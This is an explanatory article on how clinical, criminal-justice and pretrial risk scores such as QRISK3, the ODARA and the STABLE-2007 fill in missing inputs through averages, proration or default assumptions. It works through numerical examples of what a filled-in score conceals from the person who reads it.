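# Missing inputs in risk scores: how averages fill the gaps, and what the person reading the score is not told

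## What is a risk score, and why are its inputs often missing?

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as a heart attack in the next ten years, an arrest before trial or a default on a loan. A fixed rule calculates the number from information about the person, such as a blood pressure reading or a count of past convictions. These pieces of information are called inputs, or items when they are questions on an assessment form. Doctors, judges, lenders and public agencies use risk scores to decide whom to treat, detain, refuse or investigate. They often act when the score passes a set level, called the decision threshold.

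The rule needs a value for every input, but people's records have gaps. Many tools fill a gap by imputation, which means using an estimate in place of the missing value. The resulting score usually looks the same as one calculated from a complete record.

### Types of risk tool

The simplest tools add up points, and anyone can check the sum by hand. Corrections staff use one of them, the STABLE-2007, to gauge the risk that a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. A supervision officer rates each of its 13 items as no concern (0 points), some concern (1) or considerable concern (2), so the total runs from 0 to 26, as Perley-Robertson, Babchishin and Helmus (2024) explain in *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy* of correctional tools. Such tools are called "actuarial" or "mechanical" because a fixed rule, rather than the officer's overall impression,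 turns the ratings into a result.

A regression formula gives each input its own weight, which statisticians estimate from the histories of many people. One example is QRISK3, the British formula for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle derived it from the general practice records of 7.89 million patients in England, in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (2017). Its inputs include age, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index, the ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, and a list of diagnoses. In essence, the calculator multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products and combines the sum with a baseline risk to give a percentage. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, recommends QRISK3 in its guideline *Cardiovascular disease* (2023).

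Some risk scores come from machine-learning models, which have no short list of weights to print. The Sepsis ImmunoScore estimates whether a hospital patient with a suspected infection has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. The FDA (2024), the US regulator of medical devices, classes it as software that aids the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes the model as a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose results are pooled. Each tree sorts patients by a chain of splits, such as "respiratory rate above or below this value", which an algorithm chooses using past cases. The model takes up to 22 inputs, and according to MedTech Dive it gives the clinician a number from 0 to 100.

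A missing input is a problem for all three. An officer using a paper form can see the empty box and add up the rest, but a formula with a missing term gives no result. Most prediction models developed so far cannot return a risk estimate when an input is missing, according to the review *Methodological issues of the electronic health records' use*. Somebody then has to find the value, substitute another one or do without the score.

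### Two ways for a score to be right

Whether filling in a missing input does harm depends on what the score is for. Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. It is usually measured by the c-index, also called the C-statistic or, for yes-or-no outcomes, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates that occur. In a well-calibrated score, about a fifth of people with a score of 20% have the outcome.

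A score can keep all of its discrimination and lose its calibration. Take five invented people.

| Person | Predicted risk | Half of it | Had the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 5% | No |
| Ben | 20% | 10% | No |
| Cara | 30% | 15% | Yes |
| Dov | 60% | 30% | No |
| Eve | 80% | 40% | Yes |

There are six ways to pair someone who had the outcome with someone who did not. The person who had the outcome has the higher score in five of them (in the sixth, Cara, who had the outcome, scored below Dov, who did not), so the c-index is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every score keeps people in the same order, so the c-index doesn't change. But the original risks add up to two expected cases, which matches the two that occurred, while the halved risks add up to one. With a decision threshold of 50%, Dov and Eve would get treatment under the original scores, and nobody would under the halved ones.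 A tool that counts every blank as zero points can also underestimate risk.

Five people are far too few to judge calibration. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues sorted 2.67 million patients into tenths by predicted risk and compared the average prediction in each tenth with the rate of disease that followed. The c-index of QRISK3 was 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. Perley-Robertson and colleagues cite a moderate figure of 0.67 for the STABLE-2007, from pooled studies.

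### Building, testing and using

Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction*, divide the life of a model into three stages: development, when researchers build it on one set of records; validation, when they test it on others; and deployment, when someone uses it on a new person. They point out that data can be missing at each stage.

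The data used to build a risk score can have large gaps. In the records Hippisley-Cox and colleagues used to build QRISK3, only 39.8% of women and 37.9% of men had a cholesterol ratio. Only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men had values for all four of body mass index, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure and smoking status. The team used multiple imputation both to build the model and to test it, filling each blank five times with different plausible values and combining the results. They excluded patients with no postcode-based deprivation score, some of whom had moved into new houses and others of whom were homeless.

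Missing inputs pose a different problem when a doctor uses the finished model. The doctor has one patient's record and doesn't yet know the outcome. Mercaldo and Blume (2018) explain in *Missing data and prediction* that multiple imputation generally requires the original data and enough computing power to rerun the procedure with the new patient added, and a clinic has neither. Errors that roughly cancel over a million patients can still distort one patient's score. Mercaldo and Blume think both the statistical and the clinical literature understate the damage to predictions at this stage. They were proposing their own remedy, but the problem is indeed neglected. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often handle missing inputs one way when building a model and another way when testing it, and that clinical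 practice may differ from both. The published accuracy may therefore describe a procedure that nobody uses in practice.

Risk scores are sometimes calculated from incomplete records on purpose, to help decide who gets a full assessment. NICE tells general practices to estimate cardiovascular risk first from whatever is already in the electronic record, and to prioritise people whose estimate is 10% or more for a full assessment.

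### Where blanks come from

Most inputs are missing for ordinary reasons. Often nobody ordered the test, perhaps because it is expensive or because the patient seemed well. Perley-Robertson and colleagues note that in Canadian provincial corrections, a person may have a psychological assessment only if someone was worried enough about them to request one. Patients also decline to answer questions, including the one about race, and a measuring device may be unavailable when it is needed.

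Other items depend on a second person. One question in the STABLE-2007 is whether the man has ever lived with a lover. If the officer does not find his account credible, someone else has to confirm it, and the former partner or relative who could do so may be unreachable. Items about attitudes, insight or motivation are harder to score from a file than previous convictions, which criminal justice databases routinely hold. An assessor short of time has a reason to skip items that need a long conversation. The STABLE-2007 user manual does not specify whether officers may omit an item for lack of information, and in practice they do so at their discretion.

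Sometimes the missing information is held in another organisation's system. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points tool that informs US court decisions about release before trial, relies on criminal and court records that may come from several states. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) from APPR, the organisation that supports the tool's users, requires staff to check a person's out-of-state history. It also warns that the national database may not make clear whether an entry is a pending charge or a conviction. Staff cannot resolve this by asking the defendant, because the manual bars self-reported information. If the state or national database is down, staff must not complete the assessment.

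Whether a patient's weight is available to a risk calculator can also depend on the recording habits of the surgery they attend. In *Increasing uptake of structured self-management education programmes for type 2 diabetes*, a feasibility study in primary care, weight was missing for 9% of patients in one area and 29% in another. One or two practices with very incomplete records seemed to account for the differences between areas.

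### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing values by what their absence depends on, because that determines which methods for handling them are safe. The cholesterol ratio in QRISK3 can illustrate each category.

Suppose a courier drops a tray of blood samples. Which results are lost is unrelated to the patients' cholesterol or anything else about them, so the values are missing completely at random. The patients who still have results are a smaller but fair sample of everyone.

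Now suppose a practice tests mainly older patients and those with diabetes, and that age and diabetes are both in the record. If tested and untested patients of the same age and diabetes status have similar cholesterol, the values are "missing at random". The term is misleading because the missing values follow a pattern. It means that the recorded data account for any link between being untested and having a particular cholesterol level.

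Finally, suppose a doctor orders the cholesterol test after noticing fatty deposits around a patient's eyes, a possible sign of high cholesterol, but doesn't record the deposits. Among patients with identical records, the untested ones will tend to have lower cholesterol than the tested ones. Their values are missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. The average for tested patients would be too high for the untested ones.

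The data alone cannot show whether values are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing values themselves. Little's test, a common statistical check, compares average values between groups of patients with different gaps in their data. Perley-Robertson and colleagues point out that these averages can be equal even when values are missing systematically, so passing the test does not prove that values are missing completely at random. The kind of missingness can also change once the model is in use. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* gives the example of a printed score chart that includes cholesterol. Doctors who see the chart are likely to change when they order the cholesterol test.

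### One blank, from the form to the screen

Anaesthetists at the University Medical Center Utrecht used a regression formula to estimate the risk that a patient would feel sick or vomit after surgery. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) give its weights in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*. The sum starts at 0.12 and falls by 0.017 for each year of age. It rises by 0.36 for a woman, 0.60 for a history of motion sickness or of sickness after surgery, 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery, and 0.35 for inhaled anaesthetic. It falls by 0.50 for a current smoker and 1.16 for an outpatient. If the sum is s, the risk is 1/(1 + e^−s).

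Suppose a 50-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has no such history is staying in hospital and receives inhaled anaesthetic. Without the surgery term, her sum is −0.02 and her risk is about 50%. If the operation is abdominal, her sum is 0.46 and her risk is about 61%.

**Entry.** Someone types the name of the operation as free text. A colleague could tell the answer from that, but the calculator needs a coded yes or no, and that field is empty. This was a common reason for the surgery input to be missing in Utrecht. Anyone who opens the record can still see the gap. With the PSA, the gap can disappear at entry. If staff cannot determine the status of an out-of-state charge, APPR instructs them not to count it, and if no other pending charge is on file, the answer becomes "no". The manual does allow them to report a recent or serious charge to the court separately.

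**Extraction.** Software copies the fields used in the score from the patient's record. A diagnosis may be recorded only as a code that is either present or absent, with no field to show that the information is missing. The code is therefore absent both when a doctor examined the patient and ruled out the condition and when nobody examined the patient.

The Utrecht record calculated the risk during anaesthesia, when the doctor could no longer ask the patient anything, so Kappen and colleagues wrote imputation models that estimated the missing input from other information, such as whether the vascular or the gynaecology service was operating. If the estimate for this woman is a 40% chance of abdominal surgery, the calculator enters 0.4 and her risk comes out at 54%. That is wrong whichever operation she is having, but closer than the result of guessing the wrong operation. Someone who inspected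 the yes-or-no field would probably notice that 0.4 was odd, but a filled-in blood pressure of 129 looks like a measurement, and nobody can later tell the difference unless the software stores a marker beside it.

**Calculation.** The formula multiplies and adds the input values to produce one probability, which doesn't show where those values came from. Any marker of their source that survived the previous step is lost here unless the programmers carry it along separately.

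Many tools then turn the result into a category. The PSA converts its points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests, and a flag for violence, according to APPR's *How the PSA Works*. Two defendants can both score 3 even if one has a complete history and the other has an unresolved charge in another state.

In the first Utrecht trial, which involved 79 physicians, the intervention group saw the predicted probability on screen throughout the operation. A doctor who saw 54% could not tell from that number alone that the type of surgery was a guess. By contrast, APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts that use the PSA to print the result for each of the nine factors on every report, alongside the three scores. The judge can therefore see that the pending-charge factor reads "no", but cannot tell from that entry alone whether the record was clear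 or there was a charge whose status nobody could establish.

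## How do the tools in use handle a blank?

The PSA does not count an out-of-state charge of unknown status. Rules differ even between tools that do the same job. Police and probation staff who assess violence between partners scale up the known answers with one tool and leave unknown items out of the total with another. A third tool has no total, and staff explain the gaps in a written report. QRISK3, the British heart-risk calculator, uses an average for some blanks and a fixed assumption for others.

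### The average of similar patients

A patient who has never had a cholesterol test can still get a QRISK3 score. Users of the public QRISK calculator may leave the postcode, cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, height and weight blank if they don't know them. The page does not show which values the software uses instead.

Wambua, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, describe the rules. They tested QRISK3 on the records of 567,667 women who had recently been pregnant, and they handled gaps the way the working calculator does. For a missing blood pressure, body mass index or cholesterol ratio, they put in a single estimate based on age and sex. This is mean imputation. In a formula with the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, a missing x₃ changes the sum to

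w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃m

where m is the average of x₃ among people of the same age and sex. QRISK3's own formula is more complicated, with curved terms and interactions between inputs, but the substitution works in the same way.

Two 32-year-old women with no cholesterol result therefore get the same ratio, even if one has diabetes and the other doesn't. The women in that study had an average age of 32, and 91% had no cholesterol ratio on record, so for most of them the cholesterol input added no information beyond their age. When Wambua and colleagues built their own models, they left out the ratio because so few women had one, which a doctor using a finished calculator can't do.

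The argument for filling in averages is that patients often could not be scored otherwise. In *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, Collins and Altman compared a 2011 version of the QRISK2 calculator with the Framingham equation in the form NICE then used. The Framingham equation needed every input, while QRISK2 replaced missing ones with preset reference values or with estimates from what was known about the patient. In the two million patient records they examined, about 78% of people had no cholesterol ratio, and only about one in five had complete data on smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index, so a calculator that required all four could not have scored the rest from their records.

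In their test of QRISK2, though, they filled in missing smoking status and body mass index by multiple imputation instead of using the calculator's own substitutes. The imputation used whether the patient later developed cardiovascular disease, which a doctor cannot yet know.

The current software still fills some gaps automatically. In *Relationship between combat-related traumatic injury and its severity to predicted cardiovascular disease*, Boos, Haling and colleagues (2023) ran QRISK3 on 1,144 men who had served in Afghanistan. Only 28 of about 24,000 entries were missing, all blood tests or blood pressures, and the software supplied the values. Eleven postcodes were also missing, and 45 were duplicates because some men shared military accommodation. The team therefore left out all postcodes, so the deprivation score was blank for all 1,144 men.

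QRISK3 also compares each patient with a healthy person of the same age, sex and ethnic group, who has a cholesterol ratio of 4.0, a systolic blood pressure of 125 and a body mass index of 25. It uses these figures only for the comparison person. The values it substitutes for a patient's missing inputs vary with age and sex.

### Assumed absent or typical

QRISK3 fills the remaining blanks with fixed values. In applying its rules, Wambua and colleagues counted a woman with no recorded smoking status as a non-smoker and one with no recorded ethnicity as white, and they gave one with no deprivation score the median. If a woman's record did not mention a condition such as diabetes, they assumed she did not have it.

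QRISK3 gives a patient who was never asked about their ethnicity the same ethnicity value as a white patient. The first of the nine ethnicity categories that Boos and colleagues list for it is "White or unstated". QRISK2 had an equivalent category.

An average cholesterol ratio will be too high for some patients and too low for others, but "non-smoker" and "no diabetes" are the lowest-risk answers available, so when these assumptions are wrong they always make the score too low. They are probably wrong more often for smoking than for lupus. A practice that has diagnosed lupus will usually have recorded it, but 18% of the women in Wambua and colleagues' study had no smoking status, and some of them presumably smoked.

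In England, health officials for a time allowed some providers of the NHS Health Check, a check-up for people aged 40 to 74, to leave seven inputs out of its heart-risk score. These are the inputs that QRISK3 added to those of QRISK2: migraine, lupus, severe mental illness, erectile dysfunction, steroid tablets, certain antipsychotic drugs and the variability of blood pressure. The check-up does not routinely collect any of them. A general practice's computer can take them from the patient's record, but a provider working in, say, a community centre may have no access to that record. NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* (2021) let such providers run QRISK3 on the QRISK2 inputs alone and called the result a "limited QRISK3 score".

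The document gives the example of a white man of 58 who has a severe mental illness and takes an antipsychotic. His risk is 9.1% on QRISK2, which uses neither fact, and 10.4% on QRISK3 with both entered. The threshold for high risk is 10%, so whether he is classed as high risk may depend on where he went for his check-up.

Few people are in his position. When ClinRisk, the company that owned the calculator, compared the two versions, 11,554 of the people whom QRISK2 had rated below 10% (0.5%) moved above it under QRISK3, and 10,948 of those at or above 10% (2.4%) moved below it. But the people affected by a limited score are those with the conditions that the provider could not look up, and NHS Health Check warned that limited scores might widen health inequalities. It told providers to explain to patients that their score could change once their general practice received the results and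 its computer calculated a full score.

A provider without the seven inputs could also have kept using QRISK2, which remained available online during the changeover. QRISK2's developers estimated its weights without asking about mental illness, so its figure for a man of 58 is an average over men with and without such an illness, whereas a limited QRISK3 score is calculated as if he has none. In principle, then, QRISK2 is the better choice unless someone knows whether he has a mental illness. Pattern submodels extend this idea by using a separate formula for each combination of available inputs.

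### Adding up the answered items

Officers using the STABLE-2007, the 13-item tool for men convicted of sexual offences, add up the ratings they have. If m of the items have an answer, the total is

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ

and every blank adds nothing, exactly as a rating of "no concern" would.

This rule has some merit. Perley-Robertson and colleagues note that supervision officers seem to record a risk factor more often when it is present than when it is absent, especially for less conventional factors such as insight or motivation. Some blanks on those items may therefore mean that the officer saw no problem. But the rule treats an item that the officer never looked into the same way.

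Officers using STABLE-2007 skip the item on emotional identification with children unless the man has offended against a child under 14. The item is therefore correctly blank for many men, whose highest possible total is 24 instead of 26. Suppose two men both have a total of 12 from the other 12 items, with this one blank. The first has no victim under 14, so his score of 12 is complete. The second does, but the officer did not rate the item, so his score could have been 12, 13 or 14 if it had been rated.

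The Domestic Violence Screening Instrument provides a better record of missing items. According to Perley-Robertson and colleagues, who could not obtain its manual, assessors score a missing item as "unknown" and leave it out of the total. Someone who reads the whole form can see which answers are missing, but the total is still just the sum of the answered items.

### Scaling up the answered items

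The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA) estimates the risk that someone who has assaulted a partner will do so again. The Ontario Provincial Police and researchers at the Waypoint Centre for Mental Health Care created it. It has 13 items, each worth one point if present, covering the assault itself, the person's criminal history and the victim's circumstances. When some items are unknown, the assessor prorates: the average of the person's answered items stands in for each blank. With S points from m answered items out of n, each blank gets S/m, and the total is

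S + (n − m) × S/m = S × n/m

Suppose an assessor can answer 8 of the 13 items for one man, and 4 of those 8 are present. Summing gives a score of 4, and proration gives 4 × 13/8, or 6.5. If all 13 items were answered, his score could be anything from 4, if none of the five unknown items is present, to 9, if all of them are.

The table extends the example to men with fewer or more of the eight answered items present. For comparison, it also shows the scores that mean imputation would give, although the ODARA does not use it. The average comes from a study by Perley-Robertson and colleagues of 267 men whose cases had gone to a specialist police unit in Canada. About two-thirds of the items were present in that group, so each blank gets 0.67.

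| Items present, of 8 answered | Summing | Proration | Group average | Possible complete-input score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.25 | 5.3 | 2 to 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 4 to 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.75 | 9.3 | 6 to 11 |

If none of the answered items are present for a man, proration gives him a zero, just as summing does, even though five items are unknown. Proration uses the answered items to estimate the missing ones, so it adds more points when more of the answered items are present. The group average adds 3.3 points to everyone's score. That figure depends on the group chosen, and these men were unusually high-risk, so the average would probably be lower in an ordinary police caseload.

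Proration also has a weakness, because it assumes a person scores similarly on all the items. In the same 267 cases, most items were usually present, but two were usually absent: confining the victim during the assault, and ever having assaulted her while she was pregnant. If the pregnancy item is blank for a man with most of his other items present, proration gives him most of a point for something most men in the group had not done.

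In practice, assessors look up the final score in a prorating table, using the raw score and the number of unknown items. The table is in the State of New Jersey's *ODARA Scoring Form*, which summarises the official instructions for police officers. The official figure for the man in the example may therefore differ from the 6.5 that the formula gives. Officers do not prorate raw scores of 7 or more. This probably matters little, since only 6% of men in the ODARA's reference group scored above 5, according to the form's sample report.

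The same sample report describes a defendant with a score of 5 and says that over 53% of the men in his group assaulted a partner again within about five years. The man in the example scores below that defendant, at 4, if the officer sums his items, and above him, at 6.5, if the officer prorates.

An officer enters 1 if the evidence indicates that an item is present, 0 if it indicates that the item is absent, and a question mark if the documents suggest it might be present but are unclear or incomplete. These rules don't cover a file that never mentions the subject, so the officer has to decide whether to treat the item as absent or unknown. One officer might enter five zeros for the man in the example and reach a score of 4, while another enters five question marks and prorates. Officers do vary in how they use such options. Perley-Robertson and colleagues describe earlier research on partner-violence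 tools in which police and supervision officers marked items as missing even though the evidence showed whether they were present, probably in part because the officers had little time and training.

One item on the form asks whether the defendant has broken the conditions of a release such as bail or probation. If he was on release at the time of the assault and nobody knows the conditions, the form instructs the officer to answer yes. Such releases typically require people not to offend, so the assault itself counts as a breach. This is also a guess, but unlike summing or proration, it rests on a reason specific to the item.

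Training planned for 2027 will change how assessors interpret ODARA scores, according to Waypoint Centre for Mental Health Care's *The Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment Training Program*. The scoring criteria will stay the same, but the training will use new Canadian norms with a higher median score and new reoffending estimates based on criminal charges over three years. A prorated score of 6.5 will then correspond to a different percentile and reoffending rate.

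Other tools that allow proration include the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide-Revised (VRAG-R) and the Violence Risk Scale-Sexual Offense version (VRS-SO). The Domestic Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (DVRAG) combines the ODARA with a checklist for psychopathy and follows the ODARA's rules for blanks. Proration is harder on the DVRAG because its items carry different numbers of points, so a simple average of the answered items doesn't show how many points a missing one would add.

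### No score without the facts

The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence from ten facts about a man's age, history and victims. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016) allow an assessor to leave only one item blank, which is whether the man has ever lived with a partner for two years. If there is no information, he scores 0, as though he had.

The rules are strict because the reoffending rates for each score come from men scored under them. The further an assessor departs from the rules, the less those rates apply. Under the manual, assessors are to follow the rules even when doing so "feels silly" in a particular case.

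Public Safety Canada does allow exceptions to its rules on evidence. Five items concern criminal history and normally require an official record, not just the man's own account. But for some immigrants and refugees, or for old records from another state, it may be reasonable to assume that no record exists or that nobody can retrieve it. The assessor may then accept what the man says about his past crimes if it is clear and convincing. Unlike an average of other men, his account is information about him, though he may have reasons to leave things out.

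### Gaps explained in words

The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment, Version 2 (SARA-V2) has 20 items. In practice, assessors consider the item ratings and then judge the risk to be low, moderate or high, without adding the ratings up. If there is too little information to rate an item, they omit it and discuss in their report how this limits the assessment, but they can still reach a final judgement. A related tool, the Brief Spousal Assault Form for the Evaluation of Risk (B-SAFER), has the same rule.

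This avoids inventing a value and records the gap where the reader of the report can find it. However, the assessor decides how much a missing item should affect the judgement, and two assessors with the same file may weigh it differently. Omissions are also fairly common. Perley-Robertson and colleagues examined the records of 455 men under supervision in British Columbia and found that about 18% had at least one SARA-V2 item missing.

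Researchers testing the SARA-V2 usually do add up the items, but neither its manual nor the B-SAFER's gives a rule for handling blanks in a total. In the study of 267 men, research assistants assumed that the original assessors had written down everything relevant, so they entered 0 whenever the file contained no sign of a problem. This left no blanks in the data, whereas an assessor in practice would have omitted some of those items and explained why.

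A numerical score can also come with a written explanation. A form the State of Tennessee uses for two older tools, the VRAG and its companion for sexual offenders, the SORAG, has assessors describe the evidence for each item and how adequate the information was overall.

Some tools for assessing partner violence come with little or no guidance on missing answers. Perley-Robertson and colleagues found none in the scoring sheet for the Danger Assessment or in an adapted version of its manual. Users of the Idaho Risk Assessment of Dangerousness need only note when a survivor is unable or unwilling to answer. Whoever fills in the form then decides what happens to the result.

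### How many blanks are too many?

Most of the tools that allow proration also limit it. Assessors can omit up to 16% of the items on the VRS-SO and 29% on the SORAG. The limit for the VRAG-R, the DVRAG and the ODARA is between 33% and 38%, which on the ODARA means five items. According to the New Jersey form, an ODARA score cannot be interpreted if six or more items are unknown.

These are large differences. If every item carries the same number of points, the share of items left blank equals the share of points that is unknown. Five blanks on the ODARA leave five of its 13 points unknown. Under the VRS-SO's limit of 16%, an ODARA assessor could leave only two items blank, so the man in the example would get no score until someone found three more answers.

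The STABLE-2007 manual sets no limit on how many items can be missing. Only 1.5% of the 4,286 STABLE-2007 assessments that Perley-Robertson and colleagues analysed were incomplete, but some of those lacked as many as 11 of the 13 items (85%), and the remaining two could still be added into a total.

The limits apparently don't mark the point at which scores stop being useful. Perley-Robertson and colleagues reviewed some of the studies in which developers introduced these tools, and concluded that the rules on proration did not seem to be based on evidence. It is also unclear whether the developers ever compared proration with other ways of handling blanks.

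A limit on the number of blanks also doesn't account for which items are missing. Perley-Robertson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 105 samples in which a perpetrator's criminal history predicted further domestic violence better than information about the latest assault did. The ODARA manual partly reflects this in its strong advice to gather as much information as possible, especially criminal history, before prorating. But four of the 13 items depend mainly on police, court or prison records, and an officer with unclear information on all four could mark them all unknown and still be within the limit.

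## What information does a filled-in score leave out?

Suppose a heart-risk calculator shows 8% for two women, and their doctor offers treatment at 10% or above. One woman has a value for every input. The other has never had a cholesterol test, so the calculator used the average cholesterol level for her age and sex. The doctor sees 8% for both women and doesn't offer treatment to either.

The second woman's 8% doesn't show that her cholesterol was missing, or why nobody had tested it, which may itself be related to her risk. It also doesn't show how far her score might move if she had the test, or how much of the result comes from facts about her rather than from other women her age.

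### The spread that averages remove

For four more invented patients, the calculator has each one's age group (younger or older) but not their cholesterol level (low or high). The complete-input risk is the risk it would show if someone entered the cholesterol result.

| Patient | Age group | Cholesterol (unknown) | Complete-input risk | Average for the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finn | Younger | Low | 4% | 8% |
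| Gita | Younger | High | 12% | 8% |
| Hal | Older | Low | 16% | 20% |
| Iris | Older | High | 24% | 20% |

Variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. The four complete-input risks have a mean of 14% and lie 10, 2, 2 and 10 points away from it, so their variance is (100 + 4 + 4 + 100)/4, or 52. Within each age group, both patients are 4 points from the group's average, which gives a variance of 16. The two group averages are each 6 points from 14%, which gives a variance of 36. The variances within and between the groups add up to the total of 52.

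They always do. If R is the complete-input risk and K stands for the known inputs, the law of total variance is

Var(R) = E[Var(R | K)] + Var(E[R | K])

E means "average", Var means "variance", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same K". E[Var(R | K)] is the average variance within groups of people who share the same known inputs (16 in the example), and Var(E[R | K]) is the variance of the group averages (36).

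A calculator that gives everyone their group's average keeps the variation between groups (36) but loses the variation within them (16). With complete inputs, Gita's risk would have been 12%, which would have qualified her for treatment, but the calculator gives her 8%, the same as Finn.

### Risk at the average input is not the average risk

That example averaged the patients' risks. Tools that use mean imputation average the input instead and put that average into the formula. The two procedures give the same answer if the formula is a straight line, but most risk formulas are curved.

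Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, use a simple curve to show that the outcome at the average input can differ from the average outcome. An input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the expected outcome is its square. When the input is missing, mean imputation fills in 1/2, which gives a prediction of 1/4. The best prediction is the average of the squares, which is 1/3, because high inputs pull that average up. For example, inputs of 0.1 and 0.9 average 1/2, but their squares, 0.01 and 0.81, average 0.41, well above 1/4.

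Many risk tools, including the Utrecht formula for sickness after surgery, turn their sum s into a risk with the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^−s). Below 50% this curve bends upwards, so the risk at the average input is lower than the average risk. Above 50% it bends downwards, so the risk at the average input is higher than the average risk.

The woman with no cholesterol result has a risk of 8% at the average value of the missing input, so s = ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.44. Suppose that among people with her known inputs, cholesterol follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is a typical distance from the average. Suppose also that cholesterol's coefficient is 0.5, meaning that each standard deviation adds 0.5 to the sum.

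If her cholesterol is one standard deviation below average, her sum is −2.94 and her risk is 5.0%. If it is one standard deviation above, her sum is −1.94 and her risk is 12.5%. The high result raises her risk by 4.5 percentage points, while the low one lowers it by only 3. Averaged over the whole bell curve, her risk is about 8.8%.

A short formula gives nearly the same figure. If r is the risk at the average input and b is the coefficient per standard deviation, then

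average risk ≈ r + ½ × b² × r(1 − r)(1 − 2r)

The term r(1 − r)(1 − 2r) measures how sharply the logistic curve bends at that point. With r = 0.08 and b = 0.5, the correction is about 0.8 percentage points.

A risk of 10% corresponds to a sum of −2.20, which is 0.245 above hers. Each standard deviation of cholesterol adds 0.5, so she would reach the threshold if her cholesterol were at least 0.49 standard deviations above average. About 31% of a normal distribution lies above that point, which gives her about a 31% chance of crossing the threshold. The middle 95% of people with her known inputs would have complete-input scores between 3.2% and 18.8%. The doctor's screen shows "8%, below threshold" without that chance or that range.

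### Which input is blank, and why

All these figures depend on how much the missing input matters, so the table repeats the calculation for inputs with smaller and larger coefficients. The calculator shows 8% in every row.

| Coefficient per standard deviation | Risk one deviation below average | Risk one deviation above | Average risk | Chance that the complete-input score is 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
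| 0.1 | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 12.5% | 8.8% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 3.1% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 40% |

In the top row, the doctor can safely ignore the blank. In the bottom row, the average risk is above the treatment threshold, although the screen shows 8%. Each row has one missing input, so a doctor needs to know which input is missing, not just how many.

The patient's other inputs may also narrow down the missing one. Josse and colleagues give the extreme case of two inputs that are always equal, so either can replace the other exactly. More realistically, if the known inputs accounted for half the variance in cholesterol, the remaining standard deviation would be about 0.71 of the original. If the woman's risk at the new average were still 8%, the chance that her complete-input score would be 10% or more would fall from 31% to about 24%. An average based only on age and sex does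 not use the other inputs.

A filled-in score does not show why a value was missing, which can matter as much as the fact that it was missing. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* (Van Staa, Gulliford and colleagues, 2014) notes that British general practices typically record risk factors only when a patient comes in. Practices may also screen people with certain conditions more often because they are paid extra to do so. A missing cholesterol result could therefore belong to a healthy person who never sees a doctor, or to an ill person who avoids doctors.

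In another example from Josse and colleagues, the input again runs evenly from 0 to 1, and people whose input is missing have three times the expected outcome of people with the same value on record. Mean imputation predicts 1/2 for someone with a blank, but the right answer is 3/2. Even filling in the true value wouldn't fix this, because the formula also needs to account for the value being missing.

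### How much of the score is about the patient

A complete risk score describes a group of people, just as a filled-in one does. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a predicted risk as the probability of the event among people with the same values for the model's inputs. Everyone belongs to many such groups, and a model that used different inputs would give the same person a different risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

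*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) distinguishes "individualized" risk, the rate in a group of people who resemble the person on the recorded characteristics, from "individual" risk, which would belong to that person alone. If individual risks exist, a group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. Risk tools supply only the group figure.

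A missing input changes which group of people the score can describe. With a cholesterol result, the woman's score describes people who share all her inputs. Without one, the average risk among everyone who shares her remaining inputs is 8.8%. The 8% on her screen is instead the risk of people who share those remaining inputs and have exactly average cholesterol, and nobody knows whether she is one of them.

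The law of total variance gives a rough measure of how much variation a filled-in score keeps. In the four-patient example, age group accounts for 36 of the total variance of 52, or 69%. A filled-in score for Gita therefore reflects about two-thirds of the variation that the complete tool would capture.

Some critics go much further and argue that group-based scores are too imprecise to use for any one person. In one category of the VRAG, a tool for predicting violence, 35% of 116 offenders had been violent again. A group of forensic psychologists calculated that a single member's risk could lie anywhere from 3% to 91%. Imrey and Dawid reject the calculation. A group could have a 35% rate because every member has a risk of 35%, or because some have a very high risk and the rest a very low one. The rate alone can't show which is true, so an interval for one member requires further data or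 assumptions about how members differ.

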